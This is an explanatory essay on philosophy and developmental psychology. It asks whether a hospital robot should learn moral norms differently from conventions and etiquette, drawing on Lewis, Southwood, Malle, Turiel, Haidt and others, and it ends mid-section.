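# Should robots learn moral norms differently from conventions and etiquette?

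## What makes a norm moral, conventional or a matter of etiquette?

Norms are shared standards of what people must, may or must not do in a given context, and people uphold them by making demands on one another. A hospital could not run without norms, and a robot that works in one has to follow them. Nobody can write them all down in advance, because new situations keep bringing new norms, so researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence have built systems that learn norms from what people do, say and write. These systems often store the rule against hurting someone in the same format as the rule about where to queue, but many philosophers and psychologists think the two rules differ in kind. Whether a robot should learn them differently depends a good deal on how they differ.

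An imaginary hospital robot delivers medication from the pharmacy to the wards. It must wait its turn for the lift and greet the staff it meets, and it must not push past a patient on crutches or read out patients' details where others can hear. The example is not far-fetched. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) sketches a nurse's assistant that keeps quiet in a patient's room except to answer the patient's questions and to announce itself when it brings medication.

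### Norms and habits

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and enough of them demand that the others follow it. The demand separates a norm from a habit. Taking milk in coffee is common, but it is only a widespread preference because nobody insists that other people do it. Getting in line to order the coffee is a norm because people do insist on it. In the hospital, most of the staff may use the left-hand lift because it is nearer the canteen, but nobody cares which lift the robot takes. People would object, though, if it entered a lift ahead of those waiting.

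Researchers also use the word "norm" more loosely. Olson and Forbus's *Learning Norms via NL Teachings* distinguishes injunctive norms, which state what people should do ("you should not cheat"), from descriptive norms, which describe what people often do ("people often cheat"). Both can be true of the same school. A robot that sees nurses prop open a fire door every afternoon has good evidence of a descriptive norm but much weaker evidence that propping the door open is allowed.

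Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood argue in their book *Explaining Norms* (2013) that a norm can exist even if people don't follow it. On their account, a principle is a norm in a group when a significant proportion of members hold the matching normative attitudes (they judge that one must do the thing, or disapprove of those who don't) and a significant proportion know that the others hold them. They imagine a people who all condemn urinating in public pools, all feel guilty about it, and all secretly do it, and they say this people has a norm against it. Gaus (2014), in a review also titled *Explaining Norms*, doubts that invented cases like this are a good way to choose a theory meant to explain behaviour. The case still matters for a learning robot, because if hospital staff all peek at the records of famous patients while thinking it wrong, a robot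 that only watches them will learn to peek.

### Conventions and etiquette

The standard account of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis, in his book *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes it as arguably the received view in philosophy. Lewis begins from coordination problems, in which everyone wants everyone to act in a way that suits them all, but more than one way would do. Drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, and it matters little which. Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, reproduce his full definition. A regularity R in a population's behaviour, in some recurring situation, is a convention if and only if the following things hold in almost every instance, and it is common knowledge that they do:

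1. Nearly everyone conforms to R.
2. Nearly everyone expects the others to conform.
3. People have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Given that nearly all the others conform to R, people want each further person to conform as well.
5. There is some other regularity, R′, which almost nobody could follow together with R, and people would want each further person to conform to R′ if nearly all the others did.

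A convention is arbitrary because an alternative regularity, R′, exists. Keeping to the right in the hospital corridor meets all five conditions, since keeping to the left would serve the robot and the porters equally well. Taking turns for the lift fits less neatly, because everyone would rather go first. Some later writers have loosened the definition by dropping the demand for near-universal conformity, and others by allowing cases in which people disagree about which possible regularity is best.

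Lewis thought that any convention was also a socially enforced norm. Southwood and Eriksson deny this, and they seem to be right. Henderson (2014), in *Book Review*, recounts a case from *Explaining Norms* in which some friends meet for lunch at the same inn at the same hour, though another hour would have suited them as well. They loathe rules, and none of them would blame a friend who stayed away. They have a convention in Lewis's sense but no norm. In a hospital, a robot usually has to learn both a pattern that could have been different and people's demand that others keep to it. "Convention" in this stricter sense means a norm that holds because a group follows or has adopted it, and that could have been different.

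Etiquette consists of conventions of polite conduct through which people show regard for one another. Southwood and Eriksson mention the French practice of calling strangers "vous" and the Oxford dons' practice of passing the port to the left. The delivery robot's greeting is also a matter of etiquette. It might say good morning to everyone in one hospital but only to people who look up in another. Etiquette often concerns how an act is done rather than its result. Malle and colleagues point out in the 2020 chapter that a robot can deliver the same information politely or bluntly, and that people value the polite delivery more.

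### The ground of a moral norm

A norm is moral when people justify it by appeal to harm, injustice or rights, rather than to an existing rule or practice. For example, the robot must not push past the patient on crutches because the patient may fall. Philosophers have had trouble saying exactly where the line runs between moral and other norms. In *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Southwood groups the usual attempts into the Form View, which distinguishes moral judgements by their logical form, for example as universal or unconditional, and the Content View, which distinguishes them by their subject matter, such as respect for persons. He thinks both face serious difficulties and proposes the Grounds View, on which the difference lies in what the person making the judgement takes to justify it.

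Suppose two nurses agree that the robot must not read out patients' details, one because hospital policy forbids it and the other because it would expose a patient in front of strangers. Their judgements have the same form and content, but only the second nurse has made a moral judgement. According to Edmundson's review of the article in Jotwell, a journal of short reviews of legal scholarship, Southwood uses this kind of case as his general objection to the Content View.

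In *Explaining Norms*, Southwood and his three co-authors extend the idea from single judgements to the norms of a group. Moral norms consist of attitudes that are not grounded, even partly, in presumed social practices. They call the contrasting kind social norms, which consist of attitudes grounded at least partly in such practices. For example, the dons pass the port to the left because that is how people at Oxford do it.

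Practices can still affect moral judgements indirectly. If everyone in a corridor keeps right, a robot on the left may knock somebody over. The judgement that it must not knock people over rests on harm, and the convention only determines which side is dangerous. Southwood calls the practice's role in such cases derivative.

Critics have challenged this point. Henderson observes that most people who believe in marital fidelity have the institution of marriage in mind, so fidelity seems to count as merely a social norm. He also worries that a great many social norms may count as moral if people care about their practices because of harm, fairness or loyalty. In the book, following a norm means acting in a certain way because the norm requires it, while holding a moral norm means making a judgement that does not depend on any norm. People who hold a moral norm therefore cannot coherently follow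 it, which the book accepts and Gaus finds needlessly paradoxical. He would rather treat some moral norms as personal commitments that a person keeps whatever other people do, and allow that other moral norms, such as respect for property, bind only when enough people share them. *Moral Accountability and Social Norms* likewise argues that a significant part of a society's social norms are also moral norms.

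These objections seriously weaken the claim that every norm falls on one side or the other. They matter much less for the question of what grounds a norm, which we can ask even when the answer is mixed. The Grounds View gives a necessary condition for a moral judgement but deliberately gives no sufficient one. For example, a rule against letting the battery run flat might not rest on any social practice, but it would still be prudential rather than moral. The view has to take the concepts of harm, injustice and rights from elsewhere, in this case from the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who interviewed children about whether an act would still be wrong without a rule against it.

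### If the hospital abolished the rule

A question much like Turiel's sorts the robot's four norms fairly well. Imagine that the hospital's management abolishes each of them in turn.

If management ends the queue for the lift and gives medication priority, the robot may enter before the waiting porters, who have little reason to complain once they know about the change. If management abolishes greetings, silence stops being a slight, but a memo alone is unlikely to achieve this because conventions depend on people's expectations, and visitors bring theirs from outside. If management permits robots to shove people, a patient on crutches who is knocked over is hurt just as much as before.

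Confidentiality is partly moral and partly conventional. Even without a confidentiality rule, a patient would be humiliated if a robot let everyone in the corridor hear their diagnosis, and would still have grounds to say it should have kept quiet. But part of the norm would disappear without the rule, because the hospital decides which staff may hear which details and could decide differently. A robot would need to know roughly where the moral part ends and the conventional part begins.

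The strength of people's feelings is a poor guide to whether a norm is moral, conventional or a matter of etiquette. Porters may complain loudly about a robot that jumps the queue but say nothing about one that quietly says a patient's name and illness aloud, because they didn't notice.

### Moral, and morally right

We can call a norm moral without approving of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* draws here on the philosopher William Frankena, who distinguished "moral" as opposed to "immoral" from "moral" as opposed to "non-moral". In the second sense, a moral judgement differs in kind from a legal, prudential or aesthetic one, and it may be mistaken. According to the entry, psychologists sometimes forget this. They show that people judge an act in the moral way, and then mistakenly write as if they had shown the judgement to be true.

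A moral norm may be a bad one. If the staff on a ward sincerely believe that patients who smoked deserve to wait longest, as a matter of justice and whatever the hospital's rules say, that is a moral norm because its claimed ground is justice. *Explaining Norms* allows that a principle which a group accepts can be "simply awful", as Henderson notes. Valentini observes in *The Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms* that norms from etiquette up to law, conventions included, can also result from injustice and help to sustain it. Other non-moral norms, such as keeping right in the corridor, are ones nobody could object to.

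Southwood and Eriksson distinguish the principles that a group accepts from principles that are objectively valid, whether or not anyone accepts them. This distinction matters a lot for a robot that learns from people. The staff's behaviour and opinions are evidence of what they accept, so a robot could learn the smokers' norm perfectly, and even correctly label it as moral, without any evidence that the norm is right.

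### What a robot learns from, and what it keeps

In the 2019 paper, Malle and colleagues list four kinds of evidence for norms, each with gaps. Explicit instruction, on signs or in speech, is the most direct but is rare. Behaviour shows what people do but reveals little about prohibitions, since there is nothing to see when everyone refrains. Consequences help to tell norms from desires. Waiting in line for ice cream is a burden, which suggests a norm, while eating the ice cream is not. Disapproval reveals a prohibition once someone has broken it, but praise doesn't reveal a norm like standing in line, because nobody is praised for following it.

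For the 2020 chapter, Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of everyday places, such as a library or a beach, and gave them a minute to type what one is "supposed to do here" or "not allowed to do here". They compared the ten most common answers of each kind for eight places. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 were specific to one place, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. The researchers did not ask people why an act was prohibited.

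Programs can also learn norms from text. Olson and Forbus gave their program 100 sentences that teach norms, taken from etiquette books and web pages on social norms and morals, mixed with 135 sentences from simplified Wikipedia articles as noise. The program picked out all the norm-teaching sentences with few false alarms, then answered every test question about them correctly. For each norm, it records a behaviour, a context, an evaluation (obligatory, optional or impermissible) and how often people do it. In their examples, stealing and eating in the bathroom both get the evaluation "impermissible".

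The label that says whether an act is obligatory, optional or impermissible is the norm's deontic status. Malle and colleagues' 2020 chapter adds strength to it. There a norm is a tuple

N = ⟨S, C, A, D^f, P⟩

where S is the community, C the context, A the action, D^f the deontic status with its force f, and P the extent to which people obey. Force can run from −1 for the strongest prohibition, through 0 for what is merely permitted, to +1 for the strongest prescription. With invented numbers, two of the delivery robot's norms might look like this:

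| Community | Context | Action | Force | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This hospital | Lift, people waiting | Enter ahead of them | −0.8 | 0.95 |
| This hospital | Corridor, patient on crutches | Push past | −0.9 | 0.97 |

Such a record meets many of the 2019 paper's requirements for a norm-competent agent. The agent must distinguish prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions and connect them to its planning, so that prescriptions set goals and prohibitions block them. It must recognise which context it is in. It must also estimate how many people obey each norm and how strongly they demand it, and when two norms conflict, it should prefer to break the weaker one. It should organise its norms, perhaps in a network with the most widely shared ones at the centre.

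Neither these demands nor the definition of a norm behind them distinguishes moral norms from social ones. Malle, Bello and Scheutz advise designers to start a robot off with "legal, moral, and social norms" and let it learn from there, but they do not say how to distinguish these in its records. They come closest when they suggest that severe consequences make people's demands stronger, but harm is then recorded only as part of the number for a norm's force.

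Their account of compliance is even more social. An agent complies with a norm, they write, when it knows that people follow the instruction and demand it of each other, and tries to follow it for those reasons. A robot that complied in this sense would keep clear of the patient on crutches because the people around it keep clear and expect it to do the same. On the Grounds View, the dons think about the port in the same way.

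## How do children tell moral rules from conventions?

The psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg thought that young children take every rule as a command from someone in charge. A robot that keeps clear of a patient on crutches only because people expect it to would be in roughly the same position. But in the 1970s Elliot Turiel, a former student of Kohlberg's, began interviewing children, and his interviews gave strong evidence against Kohlberg's view.

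### Rules as commands

Piaget watched children play games such as marbles and asked them about broken rules, intentions and fair punishments. He concluded that young children rigidly accept the rules of authorities and only later realise that people make rules and can agree to change them, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Moral Judgment*. Killen and Smetana (2015) report in *Origins and Development of Morality* that he placed this change at about the age of eight to ten. He thought that playing with other children as equals led to this change, and that parents' authority held it back.

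According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kohlberg held that children between about two and a half and six understand wrong acts as little more than acts that tend to get people punished. In his account, they learn to distinguish morality from custom only as they mature. Turiel called this a "differentiation" model and proposed instead that, from an early age, children form their ideas about morality separately from their ideas about convention.

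Kohlberg's view predicts that if a teacher allows hitting and wearing pyjamas to school, a four-year-old will think both are acceptable, whereas Turiel's predicts that she will accept the pyjamas but still think hitting is wrong.

### The swing and the pyjamas

Turiel's method, the moral/conventional task, is an interview. The interviewer tells the child a short story in which someone pushes a schoolmate off a swing, and another in which someone comes to school in pyjamas. After each story the interviewer asks the same questions. Turiel predicted answers like these:

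| Question | The swing | The pyjamas |
|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong to do this? | Yes | Yes |
| Would it be wrong if the head teacher said there was no rule against it? | Yes | No |
| Would it be wrong at a school in another town or country? | Yes | No |
| Why is it wrong? | It hurts the other child | There is a rule, or people don't dress like that at school |

The opening question is needed because a child who sees nothing wrong with pyjamas has made no judgement to classify. The next question tests authority independence, and the one about other schools tests generalisability. The researcher scores a judgement as moral if the child thinks the act is wrong everywhere and even if an authority allows it, and as conventional if the child thinks it is wrong only at this school and only while the rule stands. But two yes-or-no criteria allow four combinations, and these categories cover only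 two of them. For example, a child who thinks pushing is wrong in every school, but fine wherever a teacher permits it, fits neither category.

Researchers code the reasons children give separately. Harm, injustice and rights count as moral reasons, while custom, social order, instructions and the likelihood of punishment count as conventional ones.

Turiel took the two criteria from moral philosophers. R. M. Hare had argued that moral rules must be universalisable, which Turiel interpreted as holding for other people, places and times. Alan Gewirth had argued that nobody can escape a moral obligation by appealing to an institution's practices. Philosophers never agreed that either feature distinguishes moral judgements, and the encyclopedia criticises Turiel for simply picking some of the disputed proposals and using them.

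Daniel Kelly and colleagues sketched a possible defence, which others developed. Chemists found out what gold is by collecting clear samples and looking for properties that the samples shared and other things lacked, not by analysing the word. Psychologists could likewise start with clear cases of moral and conventional wrongs and see whether people's answers about them cluster. If they do, the cluster probably marks a real psychological kind. Whether this defence succeeds is an open question, according to the encyclopedia, partly because nearly all the early studies used wrongs familiar from the schoolyard. The question matters less to a robot's designer, who can use information about whether people think a given rule would stop applying if the management withdrew it, even if the two criteria don't define morality.

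### What children answer

Between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, Turiel, Larry Nucci, Judith Smetana and others asked many groups of children these questions. Their moral cases included unprovoked hitting, stealing and destroying someone's property. Their conventional cases included chewing gum in class, talking without raising a hand and calling the teacher by her first name. The answers overwhelmingly fitted Turiel's prediction, and most children separated the two kinds of case by their fourth birthday, often earlier. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* puts the number of such studies at more than 100. Killen and Smetana find that children make the distinction at about age three, and more consistently by four.

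Averages like these hide a good deal of variation between the questions. Smetana, Jambon and colleagues (2012), in *Reciprocal Associations Between Young Children’s Developing Moral Judgments and Theory of Mind*, interviewed 70 middle-class American children three times over a year, beginning when the children were between about two and a half and four. The stories concerned hitting, shoving, teasing and name-calling. The researchers gave each moral answer 1 and any other answer 0, then averaged over the four stories:

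| Is the act still not OK ... | Mean age 3.4 | Mean age 3.9 | Mean age 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| as it stands? | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| if the teacher didn't see it? | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| if no one ever told the child it was wrong? | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| at home or at another school? | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| if all the teachers said that kids could do it? | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Smetana and colleagues measure authority independence with the question about the teacher who doesn't see the act. This is a weak measure because a child may think that a teacher's rule still applies when she isn't looking. The question about all the teachers agreeing comes much closer to testing whether authority can make the act right, and in about a third of their answers to it, the children deferred to the teachers. They also did not become firmer over the year. Children who did better on tests of "theory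 of mind", the ability to work out what other people believe and want, were more likely six months later to think that teachers could change the rule. The researchers take this as a sign of more flexible thinking.

Teasing and name-calling may have lowered the scores, since in some studies children apply the moral criteria to physical harm at a younger age than to psychological harm or unfairness. Still, the usual claim that three-year-olds think hitting is wrong even if teachers allow it holds for most answers, but by no means all.

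These scores cover only the moral stories. In *Developmental changes and individual differences in young children’s moral judgments*, Smetana, Rote and colleagues compared moral with conventional stories, also with 70 American children aged two and a half to four. At the first interview, the children already distinguished the two on every criterion. Only the older ones thought moral wrongs deserved more punishment.

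In 2022 Yoo and Smetana pooled decades of this research in a meta-analysis. Their main analysis combined 95 effect sizes from 18 studies of 2,707 children, whose average age was 7.3. A second analysis, for which they estimated some of the correlations, covered 248 effect sizes from 46 studies. Children separated moral from conventional wrongs on every type of question, and the overall effect was moderate. The effect was stronger for questions about authority, rules and other places than for questions about how unacceptable the act was or how much punishment it deserved. Older children drew the distinction more sharply, and the effect also varied with the rules the researchers had chosen.

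Kohlberg claimed that young children don't distinguish moral rules from conventions. A reliable difference of any size refutes that claim, so a moderate effect is enough, even if it is smaller than the encyclopedia's phrase "overwhelming victory" for Turiel might suggest. A moderate effect doesn't show that every child sorts every rule correctly.

In a study by Marie Tisak, preschoolers thought it was more wrong to push another child off a swing than to jump off on purpose, even when the jumper was hurt more. Killen and Smetana conclude that the judgement depends on whether the act harms someone else, not on how severe the result is. A single number for a norm's force, as in the records of Malle and colleagues, would not capture this difference.

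One recent finding partly supports Kohlberg. *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances*, a study from LMU Munich, followed 93 children from the age of two and a half to three and a half. Puppets harmed someone, destroyed property or sorted objects incorrectly, and the children judged whether this was acceptable. The children's moral and conventional judgements correlated at 0.78 at two and a half, but only at 0.30 a year later. Their early judgements about conventions also predicted their later moral judgements. The two kinds of judgement may therefore start out linked and then separate, as Kohlberg thought, but years earlier than he supposed. However, some two-year-olds understand questions about what is acceptable better than others do, and that alone would make their moral and conventional judgements correlate.

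### What there is to learn from

A child who hits another child immediately sees the other child cry, protest or hit back, and anyone who has been hit knows that it hurts. Since Nucci and Turiel's work in the late 1970s, researchers watching children at home and in preschools have found that victims and onlookers respond to harm by talking about what happened to the victim. Parents tend to respond to a mess by mentioning the disorder or the damage. Very little happens when a child breaks a convention until somebody brings up the rule.

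According to *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims*, children from about age three spontaneously object both to people who harm others and to people who break the agreed rules of a simple game. A learner therefore can't tell moral rules from conventions just by whether someone protests, and has to attend to what the protest is about.

Parents also respond to harm more firmly. For *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* (2016), Audun Dahl observed 26 infants at home at 14, 19 and 24 months. Mothers insisted more when a child was harming someone than when the child was risking injury to itself or causing inconvenience, and the children also complied more readily. So a toddler who hurts somebody sees the victim's distress and also hears an unusually firm "no". Observing families at home can't easily show which of these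 the child learns from. Dahl suggests following more families for longer, to see whether children learn to tell moral rules from other rules earlier when their parents respond more differently to moral and other misdeeds.

Essler and Paulus write that evidence on how caregivers' reactions shape moral development is scarce and comes mainly from laboratories. They asked 220 mothers of children aged 5 to 46 months to describe, on nine consecutive evenings, something their child had done wrong, how they had responded, and how the child had then reacted. These reports capture what parents say at home, which a laboratory visit may miss, but they depend on the mother's memory and on what she counts as a misdeed.

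In an experiment published in 1985, Smetana tried to separate what children notice about an act from what they already know about it. She described acts to three-year-olds using nonsense words, so that nobody could have taught them a rule about those acts. The children treated an act as a moral violation when she described it as wrong in different settings and as affecting someone's welfare. They treated it as a breach of convention when she described it as harmless, forbidden by adults, and wrong only in some settings. This is good evidence that three-year-olds can classify an unfamiliar act by its features, but weaker evidence that harm alone leads them to see an act as a moral violation, because Smetana also described the moral acts as wrong in more than one setting.

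To learn as children seem to, a robot would need more than a record of instructions and how often people obey them. It would have to detect when someone is in pain or upset, connect this with what just happened, and record the reasons people give when they object. If a nurse tells it "you nearly knocked him over", that is different evidence from "we keep to the right here", even if she sounds equally annoyed.

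Children are victims as well as offenders, which gives them evidence that no current robot obviously has. Cecilia Wainryb and colleagues asked preschoolers to describe occasions when another child had hurt them, and the children talked mostly about the harm and their own feelings. In other research, preschoolers rated real incidents as more serious when they had been the victims than when they had been at fault. A robot would have to learn about harm entirely from people's reactions and reports.

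### Where the distinction comes from

Turiel's own explanation is constructivist, meaning that children work out the distinction by reflecting on their experience. A child who sees one person hit another can tell from the effect on the victim that the act is wrong, without being told a rule. But nothing about pyjamas themselves shows that they are wrong for school, so the child has to learn this from other people. The nonsense-word experiment and the reasons children give both fit this account well.

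Social-learning theorists hold that children learn rules from the people around them, through imitation, reward and punishment. In the 1960s, Albert Bandura and others asked children not to touch an attractive toy, then left them alone with it. The results suggested that children pick up moral behaviour from adults' orders and example. Kohlberg objected that adults are often immoral or reason badly, so copying them can't explain how their children come to judge soundly. It also seems unlikely that many parents ever tell a three-year-old that hitting would be wrong even if there were no rule against it.

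But this counts mainly against a crude version of the theory. Parents say things like "look what you did, you made him cry" about hitting, but not about pyjamas. Someone who learned only from adults, but paid attention to their reasons as well as their orders, might well end up with something like Turiel's distinction. The interviews can't rule this out, because they show what children believe and not how they came to believe it. This way of learning may be the most encouraging possibility for a robot that learns from language.

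Other psychologists think that children rely largely on emotion to tell moral rules from conventions. In *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* (2020), Yucel, Hepach and Vaish showed a video to 32 three-year-olds, 34 four-year-olds and 64 students. Some saw a person commit a moral wrong, such as destroying someone else's artwork, and others saw a breach of convention, such as playing a game incorrectly. In all three age groups, viewers' pupils, which widen with arousal, responded differently to the two kinds of video, and viewers paid particular attention to the victim of the moral wrong. The experiment shows that children's bodies react differently to the two kinds of transgression by the age of three, but it can't show whether the feeling produces the judgement or merely accompanies it.

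Jonathan Haidt goes further, arguing that people's moral responses are mostly quick, emotional intuitions that they justify afterwards. Killen and Smetana reply that the direct evidence for this comes from highly unusual cases, and that a judgement that looks automatic in an adult may have become a habit after much deliberation in childhood. Researchers have also given Turiel's task to psychopathic offenders, reasoning that people who lack normal emotional responses should fail it. Philosophers still disagree about what the offenders' answers show.

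Nativists hold that part of the distinction, or of the ability to draw it, is innate. They rely largely on studies of infants. Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed babies of six and ten months a block with eyes trying to climb a slope. One shape pushed the block up and another pushed it down. The babies preferred to look at the helper and reached for it more often. The result has been controversial, and Killen and Smetana point out that preferring helpers is not the same as judging that hindering is wrong.

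An experiment with 18-month-olds, which Bownds (2023) describes on his blog, bears more directly on the distinction. Every infant watched an actor tear up a picture. Depending on what the people in the scene had said beforehand, this was a harmful act, mere disobedience or just something unexpected. The researchers concluded from eye-tracking and the infants' expressions that the infants could tell the harmful act from the others. The tearing looked the same each time, so the infants can't simply have been reacting to the sight of it.

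By 18 months, children have already hurt people, been hurt and heard many firm prohibitions, so a distinction between moral rules and conventions that appears this early isn't necessarily innate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes toddlers who cooperate, clash and negotiate with parents, siblings and other children well before they turn three, while adults strongly encourage some of their actions and disapprove of others. It seems most likely that infants begin with some tendency to notice other people's distress and then learn from experience which acts cause it. If so, giving a robot the same lessons as a child may not be enough, because its designer would also have to build in the tendency to notice distress.

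## Does the distinction hold across cultures and kinds of harm?

When people take Turiel's task with schoolyard wrongs, they usually judge that a serious act is also wrong everywhere, wrong whatever an authority says, and wrong because it hurts someone. If those four judgments always matched, a robot could ask a nurse one of the questions and infer her other answers. For example, if she said that breaking a rule was serious, the robot could infer that she also thought the management couldn't cancel the rule.

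Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) set out three claims behind this inference in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*. The first is that something like a law of psychology holds the four answers together as a cluster. The second is that people give the moral set of answers for wrongs that involve harm, injustice or rights, and the conventional set for all other wrongs. The third is that this is true in every culture. Critics have found apparent exceptions on both sides: harmless acts that people judge to be wrong everywhere, and harmful acts that people accept once somebody in charge allows them.

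### Wrongs without a victim

In 1987 the anthropologist Richard Shweder and two colleagues compared Hindus living around a medieval temple in Bhubaneswar, India, with Americans from a middle-class neighbourhood near the University of Chicago. Both groups thought it morally wrong to kick a sleeping dog. The Americans saw nothing wrong with a widow eating fish two or three times a week, or with an eldest son having a haircut and eating chicken the day after his father's death. Both Brahmin and low-caste Indians thought such acts were serious wrongs and treated the rules against them as universal. Shweder concluded that people in Bhubaneswar made little or no use of the idea of a convention.

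Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied in the same year that the Indians believed in harms the Americans didn't recognize. According to local belief, the son's chicken dinner would keep his father's soul from salvation. Fish would stimulate the widow's sexual appetite, and if she acted on it, she would offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. The two groups might therefore agree that hurting one's family is wrong and disagree only about which acts hurt them. Turiel and his colleagues also noticed that Shweder's Americans had given far fewer conventional answers than Americans usually did, which suggested a fault in the questions.

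This is a good reply to Shweder's examples, but researchers who can always assume that people believe in some hidden harm will never find a counterexample. Testing the reply therefore required asking people whether they thought anyone was hurt.

In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) did this with 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, wealthy Porto Alegre and poorer Recife. Half were children aged 10 to 12 and half were adults aged 19 to 26, with equal numbers of richer and poorer people in each age group. The richer adults were university students, while the poorer adults included maids and gardeners in Porto Alegre and passers-by outside a McDonald's in West Philadelphia.

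The adults heard stories about a push off a swing and two breaches of convention, plus five that the researchers had written to be offensive but harmless. A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. A son breaks his promise to his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister secretly kiss passionately on the mouth. A man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks it and eats it.

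The interviewers asked whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother the person, and whether someone should stop or punish it. They also described two foreign countries, one where people often do it and one where they never do, and asked whether one of these customs was bad. A person who said yes was judging the act wrong everywhere. The table gives the percentage of adults' answers of this kind:

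| Adults | Push off a swing | No school uniform | Five offensive stories | The same, if harmless and bothersome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 83 | 40 | 70 | 76 |
| Recife, students | 50 | 14 | 26 | 33 |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 87 | 20 | 64 | 79 |
| Porto Alegre, students | 60 | 13 | 29 | 28 |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 87 | 10 | 63 | 60 |
| Philadelphia, students | 67 | 7 | 14 | 10 |

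The last column includes only cases in which the person said that nobody was hurt and that the act would bother them, so perceived harm can't explain why its figures range from 10 to 79. Social class made more difference than city, and poorer Philadelphians answered much more like poorer Brazilians than like students at the nearby university. Haidt and colleagues found that in the groups that mostly condemned the acts, whether an act bothered a person predicted their verdict better than whether they saw a victim, while in the permissive groups harm was the better predictor.

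The children's answers are even harder to reconcile with Turiel's view. In pilot interviews, many children had condemned every breach in the strongest terms, perhaps to look good, so the interviewers began the actual interviews by explaining that some customs can differ between countries. Even so, 87% of the poorer children in Recife thought that going to school without the uniform was wrong everywhere, and all of them thought the push was wrong everywhere. The difference was too small to show that these children distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention.

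The study has weaknesses, though. Haidt and colleagues treated the wish to stop or punish an act as a sign of moral judgement, which Turiel's school rejects because people punish breaches of convention too. The study's figures support Turiel's school, since 60% of the adults would stop or punish the boy without a uniform but only 17% thought his act wrong everywhere. The researchers also never asked whether an authority could permit the act.

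The question about foreign countries has its own problem, which is that some students were probably reluctant to condemn foreigners. Between a third and a half of the students would not call it a bad custom to push children off swings, though they can hardly have thought this was a matter of convention. This reluctance must explain some of the gap between students and everybody else, but it can't explain all of it, because the gap in Philadelphia is 20 points for the swing and 49 for the offensive stories.

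Later work avoids some of these faults. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues asked people whether an act harmed anyone, along with Turiel's questions about whether its wrongness depended on authority or place. The acts included eating the family dog and defecating in a Buddhist temple. People gave the answers Turiel associated with moral norms about many acts they had called harmless.

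Turiel and two colleagues had already reported a similar case in the United States in 1991. A substantial number of the high-school and college students they studied thought incest was wrong in every country and whatever the law said, but typically justified this by appealing to normality, nature, religion or custom rather than harm. The researchers chose not to call these judgements moral, reserving the word for clear cases of harm, unfairness or violated rights. This definition protects the theory from such cases mostly by changing its claims.

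Edward Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin have a more awkward explanation for the class difference. People have to imagine different rules to see that wearing pyjamas at work would be harmless if everyone accepted it, and some do this less readily than others. In their experiment, people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas at work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. They suggested that poverty impairs this kind of thinking and so produces Haidt's results. But they didn't compare richer people with poorer ones, and the suspicion expressed in the encyclopedia is justified.

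### Spitting at dinner

Disgust might explain why people judge some harmless acts to be morally wrong. The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks that children learn all rules from the people around them, and that emotion sets some rules apart. On his view, a rule against hitting differs from a rule about pyjamas because hitting upsets us. If he is right, people would also treat a disgusting breach of etiquette as more than a breach of convention.

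Nichols told people about Bill, who spits in his glass of water at a dinner party before drinking it. He asked whether this would be all right if the hosts had said beforehand that anyone could spit in their food or drink. People judged such acts more like hitting than like wearing pyjamas, although the reason they gave was that the acts were disgusting. American children thought the acts were serious, wrong whatever the hosts said, and wrong everywhere. College students also thought they were serious and wrong whatever the hosts said, but not that they were wrong everywhere, so their judgements showed authority independence without generalisability. Students who were less easily disgusted were also more willing to accept the acts if the hosts allowed them.

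Nichols hadn't asked whether Bill harmed anybody. When Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron repeated the experiment with that question added, 71% of people said that the other guests were negatively affected, and these people were less willing to accept spitting even if the hosts allowed it. They also measured how easily people felt disgust two weeks before telling them about Bill, so that the story couldn't influence the measurement. Measured this way, disgust no longer predicted whether people thought the act would be wrong under different rules. Royzman (2011) describes the same result for incest between siblings, where perceived harm predicted people's judgements better than negative feeling did.

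Kelly and colleagues found a further difficulty for Nichols, whose theory implies that a revolting act should seem wrong everywhere. They asked about people who eat parts of their dead relatives' bodies at funerals. 74% of respondents thought this was acceptable in a foreign culture, and 56% thought it was acceptable for a group in Northern California. However, the researchers assumed that the respondents were revolted and didn't check.

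Royzman's results suggest that harm matters more than disgust at the dinner table, but the harm there depends on disgust. Bill's fellow guests suffer only because they find spitting revolting, whereas a child pushed off a swing is hurt whatever anyone thinks of pushing. A hospital robot that carries a sealed bedpan past people eating in the canteen causes the same kind of harm as Bill. It infects nobody, but it upsets the people eating, and permission from the management would do little to placate them.

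### Harm with permission

The studies above concern acts that are harmless or nearly harmless. Kelly and colleagues noticed that nobody had tested the theory's claims about harmful acts using wrongs committed by adults. Even when researchers gave the task to imprisoned murderers, the researchers described the kind of harm children do to each other in the playground.

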